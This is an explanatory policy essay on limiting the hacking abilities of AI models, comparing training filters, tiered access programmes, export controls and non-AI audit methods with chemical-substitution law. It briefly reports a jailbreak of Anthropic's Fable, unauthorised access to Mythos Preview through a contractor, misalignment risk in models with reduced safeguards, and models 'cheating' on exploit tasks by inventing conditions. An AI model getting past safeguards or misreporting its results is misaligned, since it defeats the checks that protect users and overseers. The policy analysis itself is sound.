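In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot described how it had tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model. It announced the model on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

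Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by giving an older model, Kimi K3, a great deal of further training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during that training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, when the model practised tasks and was rewarded for success. The company removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

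It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts. The released version succeeded on 81 per cent, and K3 on 33.3 per cent.

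The new training had added 57.2 percentage points, and removing the security material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The reduction may have been small because K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had learned in pretraining, which a filter on later data could not remove. A model good enough at general programming may also be able to work out much of the missing security knowledge.

The released model still programs well. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, it scored 65.7 per cent, compared with 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These scores don't show how much the removal reduced the model's programming ability, because that would require a score for the unfiltered version too.

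### Safer than which model?

Moonshot's figures support opposite verdicts on K3.1 Pro, depending on the baseline.

| K3.1 Pro (81%) compared with | Score on Moonshot's hacking test | Verdict on K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The same model trained with the security material | 90.5% | Safer |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | Slightly safer |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% | Much more dangerous |
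| The best closed models | Higher, according to Moonshot | Less capable, but harder to monitor or withdraw |

The unfiltered version is a sensible baseline for Moonshot's engineers, who had to choose which version to release. It is less useful to a government, because the public never had the unfiltered weights. Similarly, a paint company could make almost any pigment look safe by comparing it with a worse one it chose not to sell.

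POPRC's guidance compares an alternative with the chemical it would replace. By that standard, K3.1 Pro is not a safer alternative to K3, because it solves more than twice as many of the hacking tasks. One could even treat K3 as the safer alternative. K3 scored 55.95 per cent on Moonshot's own test of long programming jobs and K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 per cent, according to the company's product site, Kimi. Some programmers could probably accept K3's lower performance, and the EU's highest court has rejected the idea that a substitute must always perform as well as what it replaces.

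K3 is not harmless, however. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that British and American government institutes ran in July 2026. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

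The institutes also tested K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing, whereas the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. On Moonshot's test, K3 had done so in a third of the tasks. A score of 81 per cent on one company's test is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would succeed elsewhere.

Moonshot prefers to compare K3.1 Pro with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. The company does not want open weights to extend what AI can do in hacking, and it says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. OpenAI used a similar baseline in August 2025 in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, which compared its open-weight model gpt-oss with existing open and closed models.

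Moonshot's case has some merit, because a weaker model may add little if attackers can already use a stronger one. But the developer of a closed model can watch how people use it and block them, while nobody can recall weights after people have downloaded them. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models for this reason. Saxe wants fewer restrictions on both kinds of model, but this argument weakens Moonshot's case, because the strongest closed model is then a poor measure of what attackers can use.

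The baseline also changes over time. The British institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A rule that lets open models stay a few months behind closed ones sets no upper limit on how dangerous they may become. Each release also makes the next one look more modest by comparison, as DeepSeek's 85.7 per cent does for K3.1 Pro. The Montreal Protocol avoids this problem by rating every substance against CFC-11, whose effect on ozone doesn't change from year to year.

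### When attackers and defenders need the same ability

A refrigerant can cool a room without harming the ozone layer, so chemists could remove the chlorine and keep the cooling. A similar change is much harder to make to a model that finds software flaws, because an attacker can break in using the same knowledge that a defender needs to repair the flaw.

The two jobs do differ after that first step. A defender has to write a repair and get people to install it, while an attacker has to turn the flaw into a working break-in. A model that could find and repair flaws but not exploit them would serve many security teams well as a substitute. Moonshot's results suggest that such a model would be hard to build, since K3.1 Pro still exploited most of the flaws after the company had removed the security material. Such a model might also do little to reduce the danger, because an exact description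 of a flaw gives a skilled attacker a good start. Defenders also sometimes need a working exploit to show that a flaw is serious.

Saxe concludes that defenders should have the best tools available because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before they release it. Saxe also thinks skilled attackers can already break into any organisation they choose by traditional means. Moonshot makes a related argument for open weights, which could help people check old software that rarely gets a security review.

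*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a surge of newly disclosed critical flaws in October 2026 that strained the people who respond to such emergencies. The surge is partly good news, because developers can't repair flaws until someone reports them. But attackers can read the same reports, and many organisations take time to install repairs. Whether a stronger flaw-finding model does more good than harm therefore depends partly on how fast defenders can act on its results, so changing the model alone won't settle the question.

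For a security team, a model that cannot find software flaws is no alternative. A programmer who builds websites might hardly notice the difference, although a model that spots insecure code is useful to that programmer too. Similarly, with the protein models, an enzyme designer loses little while a vaccine researcher loses a lot. An assessor would have to judge each use separately, as REACH requires for chemicals, because a single verdict on whether a safer model exists would be wrong for some users.

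Insecticides are a closer comparison to AI models than refrigerants are, because chlorpyrifos kills insects through the same effect on nerves that makes it dangerous to people. Some of the best alternatives to it used no insecticide, and people likewise find software flaws with tools that use no AI.

A developer could also make two versions of a model and reserve the dangerous one for a few trusted users, much as the Stockholm Convention reserves DDT for disease control. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of a model. The developer can then delete that part to make the safer version.

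## Restricted access to a dangerous AI model

Anthropic offers its strongest model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public can use Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos, which it offers only to vetted users.

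Mythos is available through an access tier, a level of permission that determines which users may use a model's more dangerous functions, and under what checks. Moonshot tried to keep some hacking ability out of Kimi K3.1 Pro during training, whereas a developer that uses tiers leaves the ability in the model and chooses who can use it.

### From application to use

Tiered access to a model works only if the developer keeps the weights private. Users then have to send their requests to a server that the developer or a cloud company runs, so the developer can refuse or record requests and cut off users.

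Security teams apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which the company reorganised in October 2026. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their work and confirm that they have certain protections, such as a second login step. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak.

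| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | An individual's access covers only that person |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised break-in tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 users |
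| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Reviewing code, analysing malicious software, checking repairs | Organisations and individuals | Internal use |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security tests and research | Organisations | Internal use; the newest cyber model needs separate approval |

By default, Anthropic's users may work only on their own organisation's systems, and a firm that wants to serve clients needs a second approval. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage at every tier. It normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion.

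The tiers differ greatly in how much dangerous help they give users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models answered requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, answered 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 per cent for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and reserves for Red users, answered 95.0 per cent. Blue users still benefit because OpenAI removes a filter that sometimes blocks routine defensive work.

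Biology has fewer such programmes. Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers who need Mythos's biological abilities. Approval for security work does not relax the biology safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlled access for protein models. Under this approach, a developer could publish the filtered model for enzyme designers and require vaccine researchers to apply for the full one.

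### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic first tried restricted access on a large scale in April 2026, with an earlier model called Claude Mythos Preview. It gave access to its launch partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Within about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems and rated 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

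Anthropic chose these examples, but outside firms helped assess 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious in a separate search of open-source software. About 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were serious, so the model was good at finding flaws but tended to overstate their severity.

Repairs came much more slowly. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain open-source programs, and they had repaired 75. Part of the gap arose because many of the reports were recent and maintainers usually get 90 days to make a repair. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and Anthropic admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

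Restricted access can also fail through a supplier, even when the developer screens its customers carefully. Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview with help from someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, although they did not use it for cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026).

In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They came from more than 15 countries and included healthcare organisations and power and water companies, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

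### The American restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models. The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. To comply, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

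The government's letter did not explain the danger in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

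This is another dispute about the baseline. If people could get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing Fable did little to make anyone safer. Anthropic's reply is persuasive about the demonstration the company reviewed, but it doesn't rule out that someone could have taken the same technique further with a stronger model.

Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, while everyone else still needed a licence (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

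Before the first controls had ended, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the government's first such request before a release (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to around 20 government-approved companies (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)).

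OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to the process, complaining in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such limits keep the best tools from defenders and others. It also reported that in tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, then tested the model, and the government dropped its limits, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

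Neither restriction included anything like an alternatives test. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* points out that it was unclear what a company had to show to get GPT-5.6 early. Inhaler manufacturers, by contrast, knew the criteria and the deadlines, and could read TEAP's recommendation. A security team that lost access to Mythos on 12 June had no such procedure for arguing that it had no adequate alternative.

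Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety. The government does have one good excuse, which is the speed of AI development. The parties to the Stockholm Convention took almost four years to list chlorpyrifos, and an AI developer may replace a model several times in that period. An official who suspects a serious jailbreak may have to act before collecting evidence. But that is a reason for a short emergency order with a review date, and a fixed procedure could still follow it. According to Fortune (2026), an executive order in June 2026 called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release.

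### Is controlled exposure an alternative?

A better extractor hood over a plating firm's chromium bath reduces how much chromium workers breathe in, but it isn't an alternative to chromium. An access tier seems similar, because it reduces the number of people who can misuse the model without changing what the model can do.

Chemical law usually treats containing a substance and replacing it as separate kinds of protection. Decision IV/25 set separate conditions for limiting CFC emissions and for the lack of alternatives. Under Article 60(2) of REACH, a company can get an authorisation if it adequately controls the risk, even if a substitute is on sale.

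Containment also does not address some dangers. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards bring risks from misuse and from misalignment, in which a model may act in ways its users did not intend. An identity check that keeps out criminals would not stop a model from damaging a system while working for an honest customer.

On the other hand, POPRC includes a "system" or a "strategy" in its definition of an alternative, and it accepted changes in farming practice as alternatives to chlorpyrifos. A tier is plainly a system, and it replaces the open release of a model's weights. If a tier does the user's job acceptably well at considerably lower risk, it seems to meet the definition.

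The argument is stronger when the user never operates the model. In August 2026 Anthropic began putting Mythos 5 into security products that return only a result, such as a suggested repair. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky, because a customer who cannot instruct the model cannot ask it for an attack. The buyer of a chrome-plated tap is in a similar position, since the finished coating no longer contains the carcinogen used in plating. REACH still regulates the plating plant, and the company that runs Mythos would likewise need oversight.

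Both arguments are sound, but they are about controlling different things. The tier is an alternative to open release but not to the capability itself, because people in the tier still use the capability. Whether the tier counts as an alternative would therefore depend on what a treaty bans. The Global Call for AI Red Lines includes two relevant examples. A ban on the *uncontrolled release* of certain AI systems would allow a well-run tier, while a ban on deploying them would cover the tier too, so the tier would need an exemption.

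Even under the first wording, a government should want continuing evidence that a restricted-access tier is safe, because its safety depends on how well the developer checks users' identities, monitors its suppliers and guards the model's weights. Isobutane is different because it does no damage to the ozone layer no matter who handles it.

### A hospital audits its software

Suppose a hospital's programmers have written software that sends prescriptions to its infusion pumps, the machines that drip drugs into patients. The hospital wants to find the software's flaws and learn which ones an attacker could exploit. Its managers would like to download the strongest model available and run it on the hospital's own computers, so that no patient data leave the building.

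If a treaty lists the open release of models that can exploit software flaws, the restricted-access tier is the substitute. The hospital could apply for Defense Access, which Anthropic aims to decide on within two days, or hire a security firm. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a scheme in which approved firms use its cyber models for their customers but do not pass on the access. The hospital would lose some privacy and pay for the service. But the government could ban open release and the hospital would still get its audit, without anyone asking whether a weaker tool would have been enough.

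If the treaty lists the capability, entering the tier is a controlled use. The hospital must first show that no safer alternative would work, including weaker models, filtered models and methods without AI. Fable 5.2 would probably not count as a safer alternative, because it is Mythos with stronger safeguards.

The evidence on weaker models is mixed. Anthropic launched a code-scanning tool for all its large business customers, who used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly released model, to repair over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks. But Mozilla found about ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6. It checked different versions of the browser, so the comparison is rough, but a difference that large is hard to dismiss. Regulators would have to decide how many missed flaws a hospital can tolerate, just as the Commission had to decide how much worse a substitute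 paint pigment could be.

Suppose a weaker model finds most of the flaws in the pump software but cannot show which are exploitable. The government might then let the hospital use the tier for that step, for six months and with monitoring. To keep access longer, the hospital would have to test the alternatives again.

Anthropic already asks, in a limited way, whether a safer alternative exists. Applicants for Specialized Access, its most dangerous service, must list the activities they can't accomplish with Red Team Access, its second most dangerous. They don't have to consider a rival's weaker model or a method that uses no AI.

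The stricter reading also carries a risk, since attackers could find a flaw while the hospital is still collecting evidence. But a government that treats the tier as a permanent solution has little reason to look for anything safer, and it might never review the hospital's access. A time limit on the tier would let the hospital start quickly and still require it to look for alternatives later.

### Who cannot get in

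Treating a tier as a substitute assumes that the hospital can join it. Anthropic says it may refuse an organisation because of the laws of the country where it operates, the risk that someone could divert the capability, or the risk that a government could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These precautions are sensible, but they could exclude a well-run hospital because of its location, and the hospital could do nothing to improve its application.

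Small users face other obstacles, and those with the least help available may find it hardest to prove that they need it. An independent tester can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with specialist certificates, and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications in two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. Kenya's member of POPRC made a similar complaint about the evidence needed for a chlorpyrifos exemption.

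In the spring, when few organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos, American health systems asked to be included (Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*). But Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share security information, saw a danger in admitting more users too early. According to TechTarget, it pointed to Cobalt Strike, a legitimate security-testing tool that criminals copied and used. OpenAI took the opposite view in April and opened its programme to more verified defenders (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026).

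It is harder to make an exception for one user of an AI model than for one user of a banned chemical. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could allow one country a few tonnes of methyl bromide for its strawberry growers and keep the ban for everyone else. A developer can't publish a model's weights for just one hospital, because anyone could then copy them. If a treaty banned open release, it would have to help excluded users in some other way, perhaps by obliging developers to serve them through an approved local security firm.

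### When an open-weight model catches up

A restricted-access tier keeps a capability scarce only until somebody publishes a comparable model. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by only a few months, but UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, warned that this might not hold for the jump in capability that came with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research group, places that model about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Health-ISAC's *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* forecast that Chinese firms would match Mythos within six to 12 months.

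The wait was shorter on one test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed the attack, and by July Kimi K3 had too. K3 rarely succeeded, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success.

The new open model helps the excluded hospital, which can download it, run it on its own computers and skip the application. But attackers can do the same, so a developer can no longer keep that level of capability from a suspicious applicant by turning them away. The restricted tier was a safer alternative because it gave fewer people access to the capability than open release would have, and an equally capable open model removes most of that advantage.

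A restricted tier can still protect capabilities that open models lack, and developers keep improving their closed models. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* therefore goes too far in concluding that there is little left to debate. According to The Decoder, the British institute regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

If attackers get a comparable model after four months, and maintainers take the customary 90 days to repair a flaw, users have about a month to install the new version. The hospital might need longer, since it can't easily switch off its infusion pumps for an update.

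## Doing the job without AI

The hospital could also look for flaws in its software without AI, as programmers did for decades. Some governments already tell organisations to consider methods that use no AI, though they ask for little evidence that anyone has done so.

### Official guidance on non-AI alternatives

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, publishes a framework for managing AI risks. Under one item, Manage 2.1, organisations should consider the resources needed to manage these risks "along with viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" to make harm less likely or less severe, according to NIST's *Manage*. NIST adds that an AI system may not be the right solution for a given task.

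NIST does not define "viable", and its advice is mostly about procedure. It suggests that organisations set up a process for considering manual or partly automated methods, and lists questions they can answer in writing, such as whether their risk teams have enough authority and resources. An organisation could answer these questions without naming an alternative. Organisations can also adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. In 2022 the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, asked for "more substantial guidance" on whether to build or deploy AI at all, including how to consider non-AI alternatives. NIST is now updating the framework.

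American federal agencies have a firmer duty under *Memo 25-21* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The duty covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before deploying such AI, an agency must assess its expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes". The agency can support the assessment with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so a reasoned argument without measurements may be enough.

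The comparison is only with what the agency does now. If an office takes six weeks to answer claims on paper, an AI system will probably look better, but so might an ordinary database and two more clerks, an option the agency doesn't have to consider.

A reviewer who did not help develop the system must check the assessment, but that reviewer works for the same agency. The agency's Chief AI Officer can waive the requirement in writing if it would increase risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer's job also includes promoting AI, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls these officials "change agents and AI advocates". Under REACH, by contrast, committees outside the company examine its analysis of alternatives.

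On one of its forms, the state government of Western Australia asks departments to consider how an AI solution "is preferable to other alternatives". The question is in the part of the form about the project's intended benefit.

OMB's memo also helps settle what counts as doing without AI, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules people have set. A program that checks code against handwritten rules is therefore a non-AI method, even if no person reads the code.

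### Three older ways to find a flaw

Suppose a program opens picture files, and each file states the length of the picture's title before giving the title. An attacker writes "20" as the length but supplies a title of 2,000 characters. If the program sets aside room for 20 characters but copies all 2,000, the extra characters will overwrite other parts of its memory, and the attacker may be able to take control.

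In a manual audit, a specialist reads the code and asks what would happen if an outsider supplied unexpected input. Here the specialist would notice that the program never checks the title's real length. A good auditor also understands what a program is for, and so can spot logic errors, such as a prescription system that lets doctors countersign their own orders. But the work is slow, and few people do it well.

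Static analysis uses a program to examine code without running it. The program follows rules, and one might be to warn whenever the code copies data whose length an outsider controls. It can apply that rule to millions of lines overnight. It will miss any kind of mistake that nobody has written a rule for, and it raises false alarms because it can't always detect whether another part of the code checks the length.

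Fuzzing means feeding a program malformed input until it fails. A fuzzer takes a valid picture file, changes it slightly and opens it in the program, often thousands of times a second. Many fuzzers keep the changed files that make the program run new parts of its code, then alter those files again. Eventually the stated length no longer matches the title and the program crashes. A crash is good evidence of a real mistake. But somebody has to write the software that feeds in the files, and the fuzzer tests only the code those files reach. It would miss doctors countersigning their own orders, because that doesn't cause a crash.

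### How AI compares

An AI system can read code the way an auditor does, guess where a flaw might be, and write a test to check. It can also set up and run a fuzzer, so many systems combine AI with the older tools.

An early measurement came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86 per cent, up from 37 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier. They repaired 43 of the 54, and also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Each task cost about $152 on average.

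The contest showed that automated systems could find and repair flaws cheaply. It showed less about how much AI contributed, because the leading systems also relied heavily on fuzzing. To score, a system generally had to supply input that made the program fail, which favoured flaws that fuzzers are good at finding.

The evidence from 2026 is stronger. In June, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, which uses AI to help maintainers of open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that dozens of its engineers, working with models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, found hundreds of bugs in the first week. They proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 reports across 19 projects. GPT-5.5-Cyber also built a fuzzing campaign for zlib, a compression library, in one day, which Trail of Bits says once took skilled researchers weeks.

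In July the security firm Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, and turn it into a way to run code on the server. This took just over ten hours and cost about $25, according to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*. In Searchlight Cyber (2026), the firm's researcher warns that models sometimes "cheat" by assuming very unlikely settings or inventing conditions that no attacker could create, so the researcher told the model to attack a typical installation.

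These differences in time are too large to dismiss, but none comes from a controlled trial. Trail of Bits, an experienced firm, estimated that people would have taken "weeks", but it is OpenAI's partner in the project. The $25 figure doesn't include the time the researcher spent writing the instructions.

A fairer trial would give auditors, fuzzers and an AI system the same program and the same budget, then count the serious flaws each found. The program's flaws would have to be ones nobody had described publicly, because published ones might be in the model's training data. DARPA's planted flaws solved that problem well, although they may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

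### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a website's server. Google's security company Wiz reported the flaws, which researchers had found with the help of AI models. According to *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), every PHP version from the previous decade had at least one of them.

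People might have found at least some of these flaws without AI. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that one of its developers noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while fixing a different problem that the security firm Quarkslab had reported after PHP's first external audit in years. The flaw concerned what PHP does when a request uses up its permitted memory at the wrong moment. The security team suspected that an attacker might exploit this but knew no way to do it.

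The team worked on several repairs, but each risked breaking existing software, creating a new weakness or forcing changes on the makers of many PHP extensions. The team decided by consensus and could not agree, so work stopped and restarted over many months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and blames how the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

In July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit as part of Patch the Planet. Calif's *php2shell* credits its success to human research from 2004, when Stefan Esser found an attack that used PHP's memory limit. Calif's researchers directed their questions at the same area, and within days they had what they needed for a working attack. They reported it on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The PHP Foundation then made the repair its top security priority.

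Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol and other generally available models, without special tools. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, Calif thought that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model, and that no model could yet find "all bugs" with simple prompts. The PHP Foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the later reports with revealing how serious the problem was.

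AI's clearest contribution was therefore to demonstrate that the attack worked, which the 2024 audit had not done. This was valuable because the repair had stalled partly for lack of proof. But nobody gave human specialists the same summer and budget to look for an attack. If the security team had agreed on a repair in 2024, it could have removed that flaw before anyone used AI to exploit it.

The case also doesn't show how many flaws the AI audits missed. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including one left by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

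Still, the older methods, as people used them, left a critical flaw in place for years. An assessor should give that more weight than what a perfectly funded audit team might have done. POPRC asks whether users can obtain an alternative and apply it in practice, and PHP needed outside funding even for its 2024 audit.

AI creates work as well as saving it. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) says a team member still has to read each report and try to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that "discovery alone does not protect users", and the programme has engineers review findings before they reach maintainers.

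### When attackers get faster

A method of finding software flaws can become inadequate even if it works as well as before, because defenders need to find each flaw before attackers do. Barrier fabric doesn't have this problem, since a fabric that stops a sofa from burning this year will still stop it next year. Insecticides do lose their effect when mosquitoes become resistant, but attackers can change much faster than mosquitoes, by buying a better tool.

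Suppose the hospital hires auditors at regular intervals, and they find every flaw that has appeared since their last visit. New flaws appear at random times, attackers start looking for each one as soon as it appears, and the hospital repairs each flaw on the day its auditors find it. The table shows the share of flaws the hospital would find before attackers do.

| Time attackers need to find a flaw (invented) | Yearly audit | Quarterly audit | Monthly audit |
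|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 months | 17% | 67% | 100% |
| 2 weeks | 4% | 17% | 50% |

The yearly audit is a good alternative to AI when attackers need two years, but the same audit finds only a sixth of the flaws in time when they need two months. The hospital could audit every month instead, but it would pay for 12 audits a year and might not find enough auditors. Fuzzing and static analysis would cope better because computers can run them every night at little extra cost.

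The example assumes instant repairs, which makes every method look better than it is. PHP's developers took ten weeks to release a repair after the report of 11 August, even though several people worked on it full time.

Attackers do seem to be getting faster. Calif says its researchers used OpenAI's Codex to build a chain of attack steps in under an hour, and that a skilled operator would usually need a few weeks. After the PHP announcement, *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) described a race to install the repairs before attackers with AI could strike.

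A regulator might therefore have been right to judge the yearly audit adequate in 2024, but wrong to do so two years later. The Montreal Protocol's parties reassess their controls at least every four years, which would be far too slow here. But if restrictions kept strong models away from attackers, slower methods would remain adequate for longer. Whether users can manage without AI thus depends partly on how well the controls work.

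### Where slower methods are enough

Plenty of software does not need the most powerful search for security flaws. A program that runs on one computer with no network connection gives outsiders few chances to attack it. Many websites mainly have familiar flaws, which rule-based tools already find. An organisation that hasn't repaired the flaws it knows about would also gain little from finding more.

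The events of 2024 support this view, since PHP's security team had a serious lead but lacked the people and the procedure to act on it. Funding developers would have been a way to make PHP safer without AI. The PHP Foundation similarly says that in 2026 several people could work on the repair full time only because it funded them.

Users may also have a not-in-kind alternative, much as shutters can do part of an air conditioner's work. The hospital needs a good search method if it wants to find every flaw in its prescription software. But to stop outsiders from tampering with infusion pumps, it could keep the pumps on a separate network and require a nurse to confirm each dose change at the bedside. Programmers can also use languages that prevent most memory errors, the kind of mistake behind both PHP2Shell flaws.

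These measures have limits. A separate network won't stop a dishonest employee, and rewriting the core of PHP in another language could take years and break the extensions that many websites use. The argument for slower methods is weak for software as exposed and widely used as PHP, but much stronger for the office program or the isolated machine. A company that wants an exemption for AI flaw-finding "in all software" would repeat the chrome platers' mistake of defining the use too broadly.

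### Users' alternatives and attackers' alternatives

An alternatives test is about whether legitimate users could get the benefit without AI, while debates about AI risk often focus on whether attackers could do the harm without it. Marginal risk is the harm that AI makes possible beyond what people could do with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to assess it for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

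Chemical regulators rarely have to consider marginal risk in this sense. A kilogram of CFC destroys the same amount of ozone whatever else people could have released, but the danger from an AI model that finds software flaws depends on what attackers could have found without it.

The answers for users and attackers can differ for the same capability. The table gives four invented cases in which a government considers banning the use of AI to find flaws.

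| | Attackers could do the harm without AI | Attackers would need AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Users could get the benefit without AI** | A shop's website has common mistakes that rule-based tools can find for anyone | A bank employs good auditors, and its likely attackers have little skill |
| **Users would need AI** | Volunteers who can't afford auditors face a foreign government's expert hackers | A town's old water-control software is too large for its few engineers to audit, and its likely attackers have little skill |

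A ban would make little difference to the shop. It would help the bank, which could manage without the tool, because its attackers could not. It would hurt the volunteers, who would lose their only affordable way to find flaws while the hackers carried on as before.

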